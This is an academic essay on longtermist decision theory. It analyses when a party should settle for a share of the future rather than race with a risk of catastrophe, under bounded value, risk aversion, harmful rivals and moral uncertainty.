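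Someone who accepts such a low ceiling no longer values resources linearly, so diminishing returns give her the ordinary reason to settle. Suppose she values a share s at tanh(10s), which rises steeply and then levels off just below 1. A fifth of the resources is then worth 0.96 to her, nearly as much as all of them. If she places no value on the rival's resources, she should accept any share above 4.8% in the even race with a 10% risk. If the race carried no risk, she should still accept any share above 5.5%, so the danger of racing adds little to the appeal of a small share.

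Bounded value supports Dichotomy only if the limit falls within a fairly narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the world is not already close to it. If the world were already close, longtermists would have little left to gain. The curve must also bend over the range that humanity can affect. If a share were worth tanh(0.1s) instead, she would be on the nearly straight part of the curve and would need 44.9% of what humanity could control, almost as much as a linear valuer. Theories that cap the value of the whole universe can behave like linear ones in this way.

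Value could also have an upper limit but no lower limit. Making a utopia ten times larger may add little value, but making a world of extreme suffering ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse. If a small utopia is nearly as good as possible, and suffering could fill all of the roughly 10²² accessible star systems, then the worst outcome is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that anything more than a one-in-10²² chance of the worst outcome would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. If so, maximising the chance of survival could be a serious mistake.

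### If the best uses are far better than the rest

A third defence treats value as linear and unbounded. MacAskill and Assadi use the name *valorium* for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If almost every other likely use of resources produces less than a thousandth as much value, a civilisation that makes valorium achieves an enormously good future, and one that doesn't achieves close to nothing by comparison.

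This defence of Dichotomy undermines maxipok as a guide to settlements. If her side would make valorium and the rival wouldn't, v is below 0.001. The smallest share she should accept in the even race with a 10% risk is then almost exactly 45% again.

But few governments are likely to spend everything on the best possible use. Suppose her own side would devote 2% of its resources to valorium and the rival 1%, and all their other uses were a thousandth as good. Then v would be about 0.52, and she should accept 34%. When the best uses are this much better than others, she has to compare how much each side would devote to them, because how pleasant a society is to live in is a poor guide to its value.

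The evidence for such extreme differences is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may rise in a similar way.

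MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two lives. One offers ten years as good as the best experiences they have ever had, and the other offers three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of no net wellbeing. Both authors think the first life is intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse, which suggests that the best possible experiences are not a thousand times better than the best familiar ones. But people may be unable to imagine how good experience could be, since humans didn't evolve to be happy, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

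They accept that almost all possible ways of arranging matter are worthless, but deny that this makes almost all *likely* uses of it worthless. Most ways of arranging matter don't make a working car, yet General Motors regularly makes working cars. A rival that tries to do good may likewise produce far more value than a random arrangement would.

### Averaging over the theories

A linear valuer doesn't need to decide which of these theories is right. Both sides of the condition for settling are linear in v, so she can use the average value of v, as long as her uncertainty about v is independent of the odds and the risk. If she thinks v is equally likely to be 1 (because values converge) or 0 (because the best uses are extreme), she should use 0.5 and accept any share above 35%.

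That average is right only if her own side's resources would be equally valuable under both theories. If they would be worth ten times as much when the best uses are extreme, she should give that possibility ten times the weight. The effective v then falls to about 0.09, and the smallest share she should accept rises to 44%.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that anyone can confidently make such comparisons between moral theories. One method treats the best possible outcome as equally good under every theory, which removes the extra weight. Another fixes the value of a familiar event, such as stubbing a toe, across theories, and so gives more weight to theories with enormous upsides. Someone who uses the second method has to consider theories on which the best uses are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than ordinary ones. Unless her confidence in those theories falls as fast as their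 upsides grow, the most extreme ones will dominate her decision.

### Divided futures and lasting shares

The division of resources is a more basic problem for Dichotomy, because it applies even if values often converge or the best uses of resources are extremely good. Some groups may use their resources in the best way while others waste theirs. Even if each galaxy is either superb or nearly worthless, the value of the whole future then depends on how many galaxies each group controls. The same can happen within a group if people split their budgets between moral and selfish ends.

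In a two-party settlement with v at 0, each extra percentage point of resources for her side adds 1% of the best possible future's value. MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to work on *grand challenges*, events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Negotiating an extra 0.1 percentage points of resources for the better side would meet that threshold.

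Division is less of a problem for Dichotomy when very many groups share the future. Their good and bad choices may largely average out, so that little except preventing an early catastrophe would change the total value. But when two powers divide everything between them, changing the split can have a large effect.

All this assumes the division lasts. Some people defend a focus on extinction by arguing that its effects are permanent, while even wars and dictatorships eventually stop mattering. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* replies that AI could make institutions permanent, because digital enforcers can copy themselves exactly, store backups and check that their goals haven't changed. Vast distances may also make star systems easier to defend than to attack, so the first groups to settle them could keep them indefinitely. *Against Maxipok* considers some kind of lock-in at least as likely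 as extinction in the coming century.

If they are wrong, a linear valuer should care less about the initial split. Suppose there is a 50% chance that neither a settlement's division nor a race's result will last, and that each side will end up with half of whatever survives. The smallest share she should accept instead of the even race with a 10% risk then falls from 45% to 40%.

Someone who thinks the effects of everything except extinction fade over time still has no reason to follow maxipok as Bostrom states it. An AI that replaced humanity would continue a civilisation that began on Earth, so a takeover would not be extinction in the relevant sense. They should try to keep that civilisation going in some form and leave most AI takeovers out of r.

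### A rule of thumb with exceptions

Bostrom called maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion" and said it was "not a principle of absolute validity". Its purpose is to help altruists set priorities and avoid spending their limited efforts on projects that do much less good.

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Owen Cotton-Barratt says he thinks calling maxipok false is a category mistake, because maxipok is a heuristic. Heuristics sometimes give the wrong answer, and they should be judged by whether they do better than other rules people might use. He also thinks MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger claim than Bostrom made, namely that any action close to the best overall must also do nearly as much as possible to reduce existential risk. Before giving up maxipok, Cotton-Barratt would want practical guidance on how to find better actions, not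 just proof that some exist.

He finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He suspects that most decisions that could permanently steer civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Such losses are themselves existential catastrophes, so maxipok already covers them. But he accepts that there are exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that would do good things with its half and one that wouldn't.

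A linear valuer who is offered a settlement is in almost exactly the situation that exception describes. Maxipok may still be a good guide to choosing a career or a charity, where nobody is offering her a share of the future. When she does have an offer, she can compare the value of settling with the value of racing, which is the practical alternative Cotton-Barratt asks for.

To follow maxipok, she only has to know whether r is greater than c, while the fuller condition also depends on p and v, which she can only guess. Rivals who disagree about what makes a good future may also find it easier to agree on preventing extinction. These advantages of maxipok matter when the alternative is no agreement.

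Maxipok is least useful for choosing between two agreements. Suppose one carries a 1% risk and gives her half of everything, while the other carries no risk but gives her only a tenth. If she follows maxipok, she should choose the safe one. But if v is 0, the riskier agreement is worth 0.495 to her and the safe one 0.10. The safe agreement is better only if v is above about 0.975.

A follower of maxipok can also reject a settlement that is better than racing. Consider a weak party with a 10% chance of winning a race that carries a 10% risk. When v is 0, the race is worth 0.09 to that party, while an equal settlement with a 12% risk is worth 0.44. A follower of maxipok would still choose the race because it is slightly safer. The race is the better choice only if v is above about 0.95.

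A rival could exploit someone it knew followed maxipok by offering her 1% of the future in a perfectly safe settlement and refusing to go higher. Suppose the race were even and carried a 10% risk. If v were 0, she would accept a settlement worth 0.01 over a race worth 0.45. She would lose very little by accepting if v were 0.8, since the settlement would be worth 0.802 and the race 0.81.

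## Increasing returns, harmful rivals and aversion to risk

The threshold p(1 − r) applies to someone who values resources linearly, is risk-neutral, and thinks a rival would at worst waste its resources. Few people fit this description exactly. In an even race with a 10% risk of catastrophe, the threshold is 45%, but some departures from these assumptions would raise it well above that, and others would make it much lower.

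### When value rises faster than the share

Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. An even chance of turning all reachable matter, M, into one brain has an expected value of M²/2. A guaranteed half of the matter would make a brain worth (M/2)², or M²/4. This agent would therefore rather gamble than accept half, even if it is entirely altruistic.

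If a share s is worth s^k, the valuer should settle when

s > [p(1 − r)]^(1/k).

With k = 2, the threshold is the square root of p(1 − r), so she needs 67% in the even race with a 10% risk.

| Exponent (k) | 1% race risk | 10% race risk | 30% race risk | 50% race risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 49.5% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| 1.1 | 53% | 48% | 39% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 63% | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 (quadratic) | 70% | 67% | 59% | 50% |

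When the risk from racing is small, even slightly increasing returns can make racing better than an equal split. At a 10% risk, a party with an even chance of winning should refuse an equal split once k exceeds about 1.15. If two evenly matched rivals both have quadratic returns (k = 2), there is a split they both prefer to racing only if the risk is above 50%. If one rival instead has a 90% chance of winning, such a split exists once the risk exceeds 37.5%.

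Rivals with increasing returns could still agree on a lottery. A fair draw for control of everything gives each a 50% chance, while a race with a 10% risk gives each only 45%. Each side would accept any chance above p(1 − r), so the range of acceptable lotteries is as wide as the range of acceptable splits between linear rivals. Increasing returns therefore make division unattractive, but both sides still have a reason to avoid a race. As with any such lottery, the agreement would be difficult to enforce.

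A convincing reason for value to rise this way is hard to find. Tomasik's example depends on building one enormous mind, and the speed of light limits how well such a mind could work. The Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light-years across, so a signal from its edge takes 55 million years to reach the centre. Tomasik estimates that its galaxies might exchange 10,000 rounds of messages before cosmic expansion separated them, and a brain of that size would be about as slow. If a single mind can't usefully be larger than a galaxy, value might rise with the square of resources up to that size. Beyond it, the valuer would want more galaxy-sized minds, so with billions of galaxies to divide, value for her would rise linearly with resources.

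A more ordinary source of increasing returns is the need to guard a divided future. If two powers had to spend a quarter of all resources on deterring each other, sole control would be worth more than twice as much as half, and she would need a 60% share instead of 45%. This is quite plausible, but the rival would have to spend just as much on deterrence, so both sides have a reason to reduce that spending.

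A theory that limits how bad the universe can be could also have increasing returns, because its value curve gets steeper as it rises from that lower limit. But if the universe already contains vast suffering elsewhere, such a theory is close to linear in practice, for the same reason as a theory with an upper limit.

Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare, and these examples give little reason to disagree. People who want to end suffering everywhere have linear returns if they care about the total amount of suffering. They might appear to have increasing returns because they would take little comfort in ending suffering in half the cosmos, but they object to a split because of what the rival would do with the other half.

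### Rivals who would do harm

*Suffering risks*, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. If a rival's use of resources would do more harm than good, she places a negative value, v, on each unit in its hands. Her condition for settling stays the same, but she needs a larger share. In the even race with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a v of −0.5 raises her threshold from 45% to 48%. Avoiding catastrophe is worth less to her because it also preserves the rival's chance to do harm, and she loses each unit she concedes to a rival that will do harm with it.

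| Value of the rival's resources (v) | 10% race risk | 30% race risk | 50% race risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| −0.5 | 48% | 45% | 42% |
| −1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −2 | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| −10 | 54% | 62% | 70% |

At even odds and a v of −1, the good her side would do if it won exactly offsets the harm the rival would do. A future that avoids catastrophe then has an expected value of zero, so the danger of the race makes no difference to her. If v is below −1, that expected value is negative and she sees catastrophe as preventing more harm than good, so a more dangerous race makes her *more* demanding.

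At a 10% risk, she never needs more than 55% of all resources to accept a deal, however harmful she thinks the rival is. The rival can expect 45% from the race, so someone who cared only about limiting its share should accept any deal that gave it less. A linear rival that doesn't consider her side harmful would accept anything above 45%, which leaves a narrow range of splits that both would accept. If each side puts v at −1 or lower for the other, no such range is left.

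She may also choose a settlement that she considers worse than extinction. With v at −2 and a 10% risk, a 55% share is worth −0.35 to her and the race −0.45. She would need two-thirds of the resources before she preferred the settlement to extinction. But an AI takeover, unlike extinction, might not leave the universe empty. If a catastrophe had a value of −1 because the AI caused suffering, the smallest share she would accept would fall from 52% to 48%, and avoiding catastrophe would again be a reason to settle.

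Forethought expects some future actors to try to maximise the good and a much smaller number to try to maximise the bad. Harm seems more likely to arise as a by-product of other goals. Tomasik's examples include a robotics company that trains its machines with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and a deep ecology movement that would preserve wild ecosystems along with all the suffering in them.

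Because v is a ratio, it can be negative even if the rival is not monstrous. Suppose her side would devote 10% of its resources to excellent ends and the rest to neutral ones. The rival would also devote 10% to excellent ends, but another 15% would produce suffering that is as bad, per unit of resources, as those ends are good. The rival's net contribution is then −5%, compared with her side's 10%, so v is −0.5.

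It is unclear whether suffering can be as bad as happiness is good. In humans, terrible pain is much easier to cause than rapturous joy. Forethought attributes this to evolution, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Minds with a different origin might be capable of joy as intense as the worst human pain.

An agreement can raise v here too, by limiting how the parties use their shares. If the settlement in the example requires the rival to cut its harmful activity from 15% of its resources to 10%, the rival's net contribution becomes zero. The race has no such limit and is still worth 0.225 to her, so she should accept any share above 22.5%. If the rival gave up the harmful activity altogether, she should accept any share at all.

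The rival may lose little by accepting such limits. Tomasik imagines that people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals ask the deep ecologists to let them remove 60% of it, starting with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects. The ecologists would keep some animals of every species, and perhaps have lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. Each side might consider this outcome 60% as good as complete victory, and so prefer it to an evenly matched contest. In the robot example, the compromise is a law that permits the painful algorithm only when the company shows an ethics committee a clear need for it.

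A valuer who makes concessions in exchange for such limits gives her rival a reason to seem more harmful than it is. If a harmless rival convinced her that it would otherwise cause suffering, and then promised to cause none on balance, she would accept 22.5% instead of 45%. She should therefore make concessions only to prevent harm that the rival had its own reasons to cause.

Checking compliance may also be very hard over cosmic distances. Tomasik points out that settlers in distant galaxies could destroy the inspectors. He suggests giving each faction a presence in every galaxy, so that each can watch the others there. The parties could instead agree on a single compromise design for their settlements before the first self-replicating probes leave. This plan would prevent anyone from cheating by settling more than their share, but it works only if the systems in charge keep their goals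 for billions of years.

### Weighting the worse outcomes

Like Bob, who would rather have a sure $50 than a coin flip for $100 although he values every dollar equally, a linear valuer may dislike the gamble itself. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the formula. Order the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The gamble is then worth

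u₁ + w(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + w(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The function w converts each probability into a weight, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. If w(q) = q², improvements that happen only in the better cases count for less. This is the same as valuing a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries.

With v at 0, the even race with a 10% risk gives the valuer everything with probability 0.45 and nothing otherwise. Squaring 0.45 gives 0.2025, so she should accept any safe share above about 20%.

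Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates weaker aversion with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. One reserve guarantees her 49 new species, and another offers an even chance of 100 or none. An exponent just above 1.03 is enough to make her choose the guarantee. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's view that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable risk aversion.

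| Exponent in w(q) = q^k | Sure share worth as much as an even chance of everything | Threshold in the even race with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 50% | 45% |
| 1.03 (just enough for Sheila) | 49% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 2.58 (near Buchak's limit) | 17% | 13% |

Two evenly matched rivals who value the future in proportion to their share, but square their probability of winning, have reason to settle even if racing carries no risk of catastrophe. Each treats a 50% chance of winning everything as worth 25% of the future, so each would accept any larger share, which leaves half the future to bargain over. A 10% risk of catastrophe widens that range by only about 10 percentage points.

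Diminishing returns can produce the same threshold. A risk-neutral person who values a share at its square root also settles for anything above 20% in the even race. But she and someone who values resources linearly but squares her probabilities would value a gamble differently if each already held half the future and could try for the other half without risking what she had. The person who squares her probabilities would value an even chance of the second half as much as a sure extra 12.5% of all resources. The person with diminishing returns would value it as much as a sure extra 23%, because the guaranteed half removes most of her reason for caution.

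Someone who is risk-neutral and values resources linearly can gain by trading with more cautious people. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of Annie, who is risk-neutral, and Bob, who has logarithmic utility. Either both will receive 100 units or both will receive 10, with equal probability. Bob promises Annie 30 units in the first case, and she promises him 8 in the second. The trade raises her expected holdings from 55 to 66 units, and raises the guaranteed amount Bob would accept in place of his gamble from 31.6 to 35.5. Bob is cautious because of diminishing returns, but the same kind of trade could work with someone who gives more weight to worse outcomes.

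### Whether an altruist may be cautious

The case for caution begins with Pettigrew's argument that consequentialism, the view that the best acts are those with the best results, ranks outcomes but leaves open how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. If Sheila may reasonably choose the sure 49 birds, it is hard to see why someone who could save 49 lives for certain must instead gamble on an even chance of saving 100.

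Many people's choices also conflict with expected utility. In the Allais paradox, people tend to prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility, but risk-weighted utility can permit both. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* says that a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin strongly suggests that diminishing returns can't fully explain plausible levels of caution. Pettigrew's *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015) defends the orthodox theory, arguing that it can accommodate every preference Buchak's theory allows. If so, the dispute is partly about how to describe a cautious person, who would accept the same settlements either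 way.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that altruists should ignore risk because, over a long series of decisions, all but the most cautious would prefer a policy of always maximising expected value. For example, someone who squares her probabilities values a single 50% chance of everything at 25% of its full value, but she values a hundred independent 50% chances, each for 1% of everything, at about 47%. A race for control of the future is close to the worst case for this argument, because it happens once and far outweighs every other decision she will make.

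Inconsistency over time is a more serious objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most widely discussed. Suppose a valuer who squares her probabilities can sign a safe deal for 60%. News will soon change her chance of winning to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability, and the race risk is 10%. Before the news, keeping the deal whatever happens is worth 0.60 to her, while planning to break it if she is ahead is worth about 0.56. Once she learns that she is ahead, racing is worth 0.81², or about 0.66, so she wants to break the deal. She therefore has her own reason to bind herself in advance, and her rival also needs her to do so.

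Risk aversion can produce even stranger results. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) imagine two planets that have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and will otherwise both become dystopias. Someone who squares her probabilities prefers extinction on both planets to letting both continue. If humanity waits before ending itself, it has a 50% chance of developing the means to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. She should want that ability, yet squaring her probabilities makes waiting worse than immediate extinction, because adding a middling outcome reduces the weight on the best outcome by more than it reduces the weight on the worst.

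### Caution on behalf of others

Pettigrew argues that even a risk-neutral person should sometimes choose cautiously for other people. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope without being able to consult them. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that cautious attitudes deserve extra weight when a decision could harm people. A government deciding whether to race would then have to give extra weight to its more cautious citizens and, on his view, to cautious people in future generations.

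Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer the simpler explanation that the leader has a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without first asking how they feel about risk. They also point out that our choices affect which future people exist and how cautious those people are. Suppose a woman can have a timid child now, whose future would be uncertain, or a bold child later, who would be certain of a merely satisfactory life. If she must follow the attitude to risk of whichever child she has, either choice turns out to be wrong.

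Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to mean working out how good a gamble is for each person, by that person's own standards, and then combining the results. But if someone will exist only if the gamble turns out a certain way, there is no fact about how good the whole gamble is for them. Nearly everyone affected by an AI race is in that position, so anyone who wants to be cautious on behalf of future people needs a justification other than respect for those people's attitudes to risk.

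### When caution favours extinction

Aversion to risk makes a settlement more attractive only if the settlement removes the worst outcomes. Pettigrew's main example shows why this condition matters. In one possible future, 10 billion people at a time live extraordinarily good lives for a billion years. In another, the same number live lives of equally extreme suffering for just as long. He gives the happy future a probability of one in 100,000 and the miserable one a probability of one in 10 million, with most of the remaining probability on something mediocre. Judged by expected value, preventing extinction is clearly good, because the happy future is a hundred times likelier than the miserable one.

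With an exponent of 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises to about one in 7 million. The miserable future then counts for nearly five times as much, so a moderately cautious utilitarian should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity over one that tries to prevent extinction. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion. He expects many people to treat it as a reason to reject the longtermist's account of value or consequentialism itself, and remains agnostic. The result also depends on his assumptions and, at this exponent, reverses if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as the miserable one is bad.

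A harmful rival creates the same problem in an AI race. If v is −0.5, the even race with a 10% risk has an expected value of 0.225. Someone who squares her probabilities values it at −0.15, so she would prefer extinction to the race. She would accept 24% of the resources to avoid the race, but would need more than a third to prefer the settlement to extinction.

Even so, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that causing extinction is unlikely to be the best response. Any given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes good or middling futures more likely rather than extinction, however cautious one is. And the realistic ways of causing extinction, such as war, engineered pathogens or reckless AI development, would probably make a miserable future more likely too. In a negotiation, she could address the cruel uses she fears directly, by seeking a clause against them.

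### Partial belief in linear value

Many people who take linear value seriously are unsure that it is correct. They can first check whether an offer is acceptable on every view they find credible. In the even race with a 10% risk, an equal split is acceptable if value is linear, if returns diminish, if caution is justified, or if the rival is somewhat harmful. It is not acceptable if value is quadratic or v is below −1.

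When the views disagree, she could *maximise expected choiceworthiness* by weighting the value of each option on each theory by her confidence in that theory. This requires a common scale. Suppose she divides her confidence between linear value and a theory with a low ceiling, on which a fifth of all resources is nearly as good as everything. If the best possible future is equally good on both theories, a 50% credence in linear value gives a threshold of only 11%. If the whole future matters 100 times more on the linear theory, that theory largely determines her choice.

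| Credence in linear value | Threshold if both theories have equal stakes | Threshold if linear stakes are 100 times greater |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 11% | 44% |
| 90% | 39% | 45% |
| 100% | 45% | 45% |

The choice of scale can therefore matter more than her credence, and can let a theory she barely believes dominate her decision. Suppose she is almost certain that value is linear, but gives the quadratic theory a one-in-a-billion credence. If a single galaxy has the same value under both theories, 20 billion galaxies are 20 billion times as valuable under the quadratic theory as under the linear one, and her threshold rises from 45% to 66%. If the best possible future has the same value under both theories instead, the quadratic theory makes no noticeable difference to her threshold.

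Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls this problem *fanaticism* and examines three possible remedies, namely bounded value, departures from risk neutrality and different common scales. Forethought suspects that methods which let extreme theories dominate give too much weight to enormous upsides. That is a good reason for a valuer not to turn down half the cosmos because of a theory with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, but it doesn't settle which scale she should use instead.

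A settlement could also make each party's share depend on which moral theory turns out to be true. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes Ava, who gives a 10% chance to a moral theory on which resources do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way, and each has 50 units. If Ben agrees to give Ava all his resources if the theory is true, and she agrees to give him 6 units if it is false, her expected impact nearly doubles, from 545 to 1,040, and Ben also gains slightly in expectation.

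The person who thinks linear value and the low ceiling are equally likely could make a similar trade. On the equal-stakes scale, a fixed half of the future is worth 0.75 to her. A deal that gave her 80% of the future if value is linear and 20% if the low ceiling holds would be worth 0.88. A linear rival who also thought the two equally likely would still expect half of the future.

The two sides would have to agree on who decides. The Forethought article suggests an AI model from a developer both sides roughly trust. The model would answer a question they had worded together, or cancel the deal if it couldn't reach a conclusion. Both sides would need to sign before anyone knew the answer, because afterwards the side that stood to lose would have no reason to sign.
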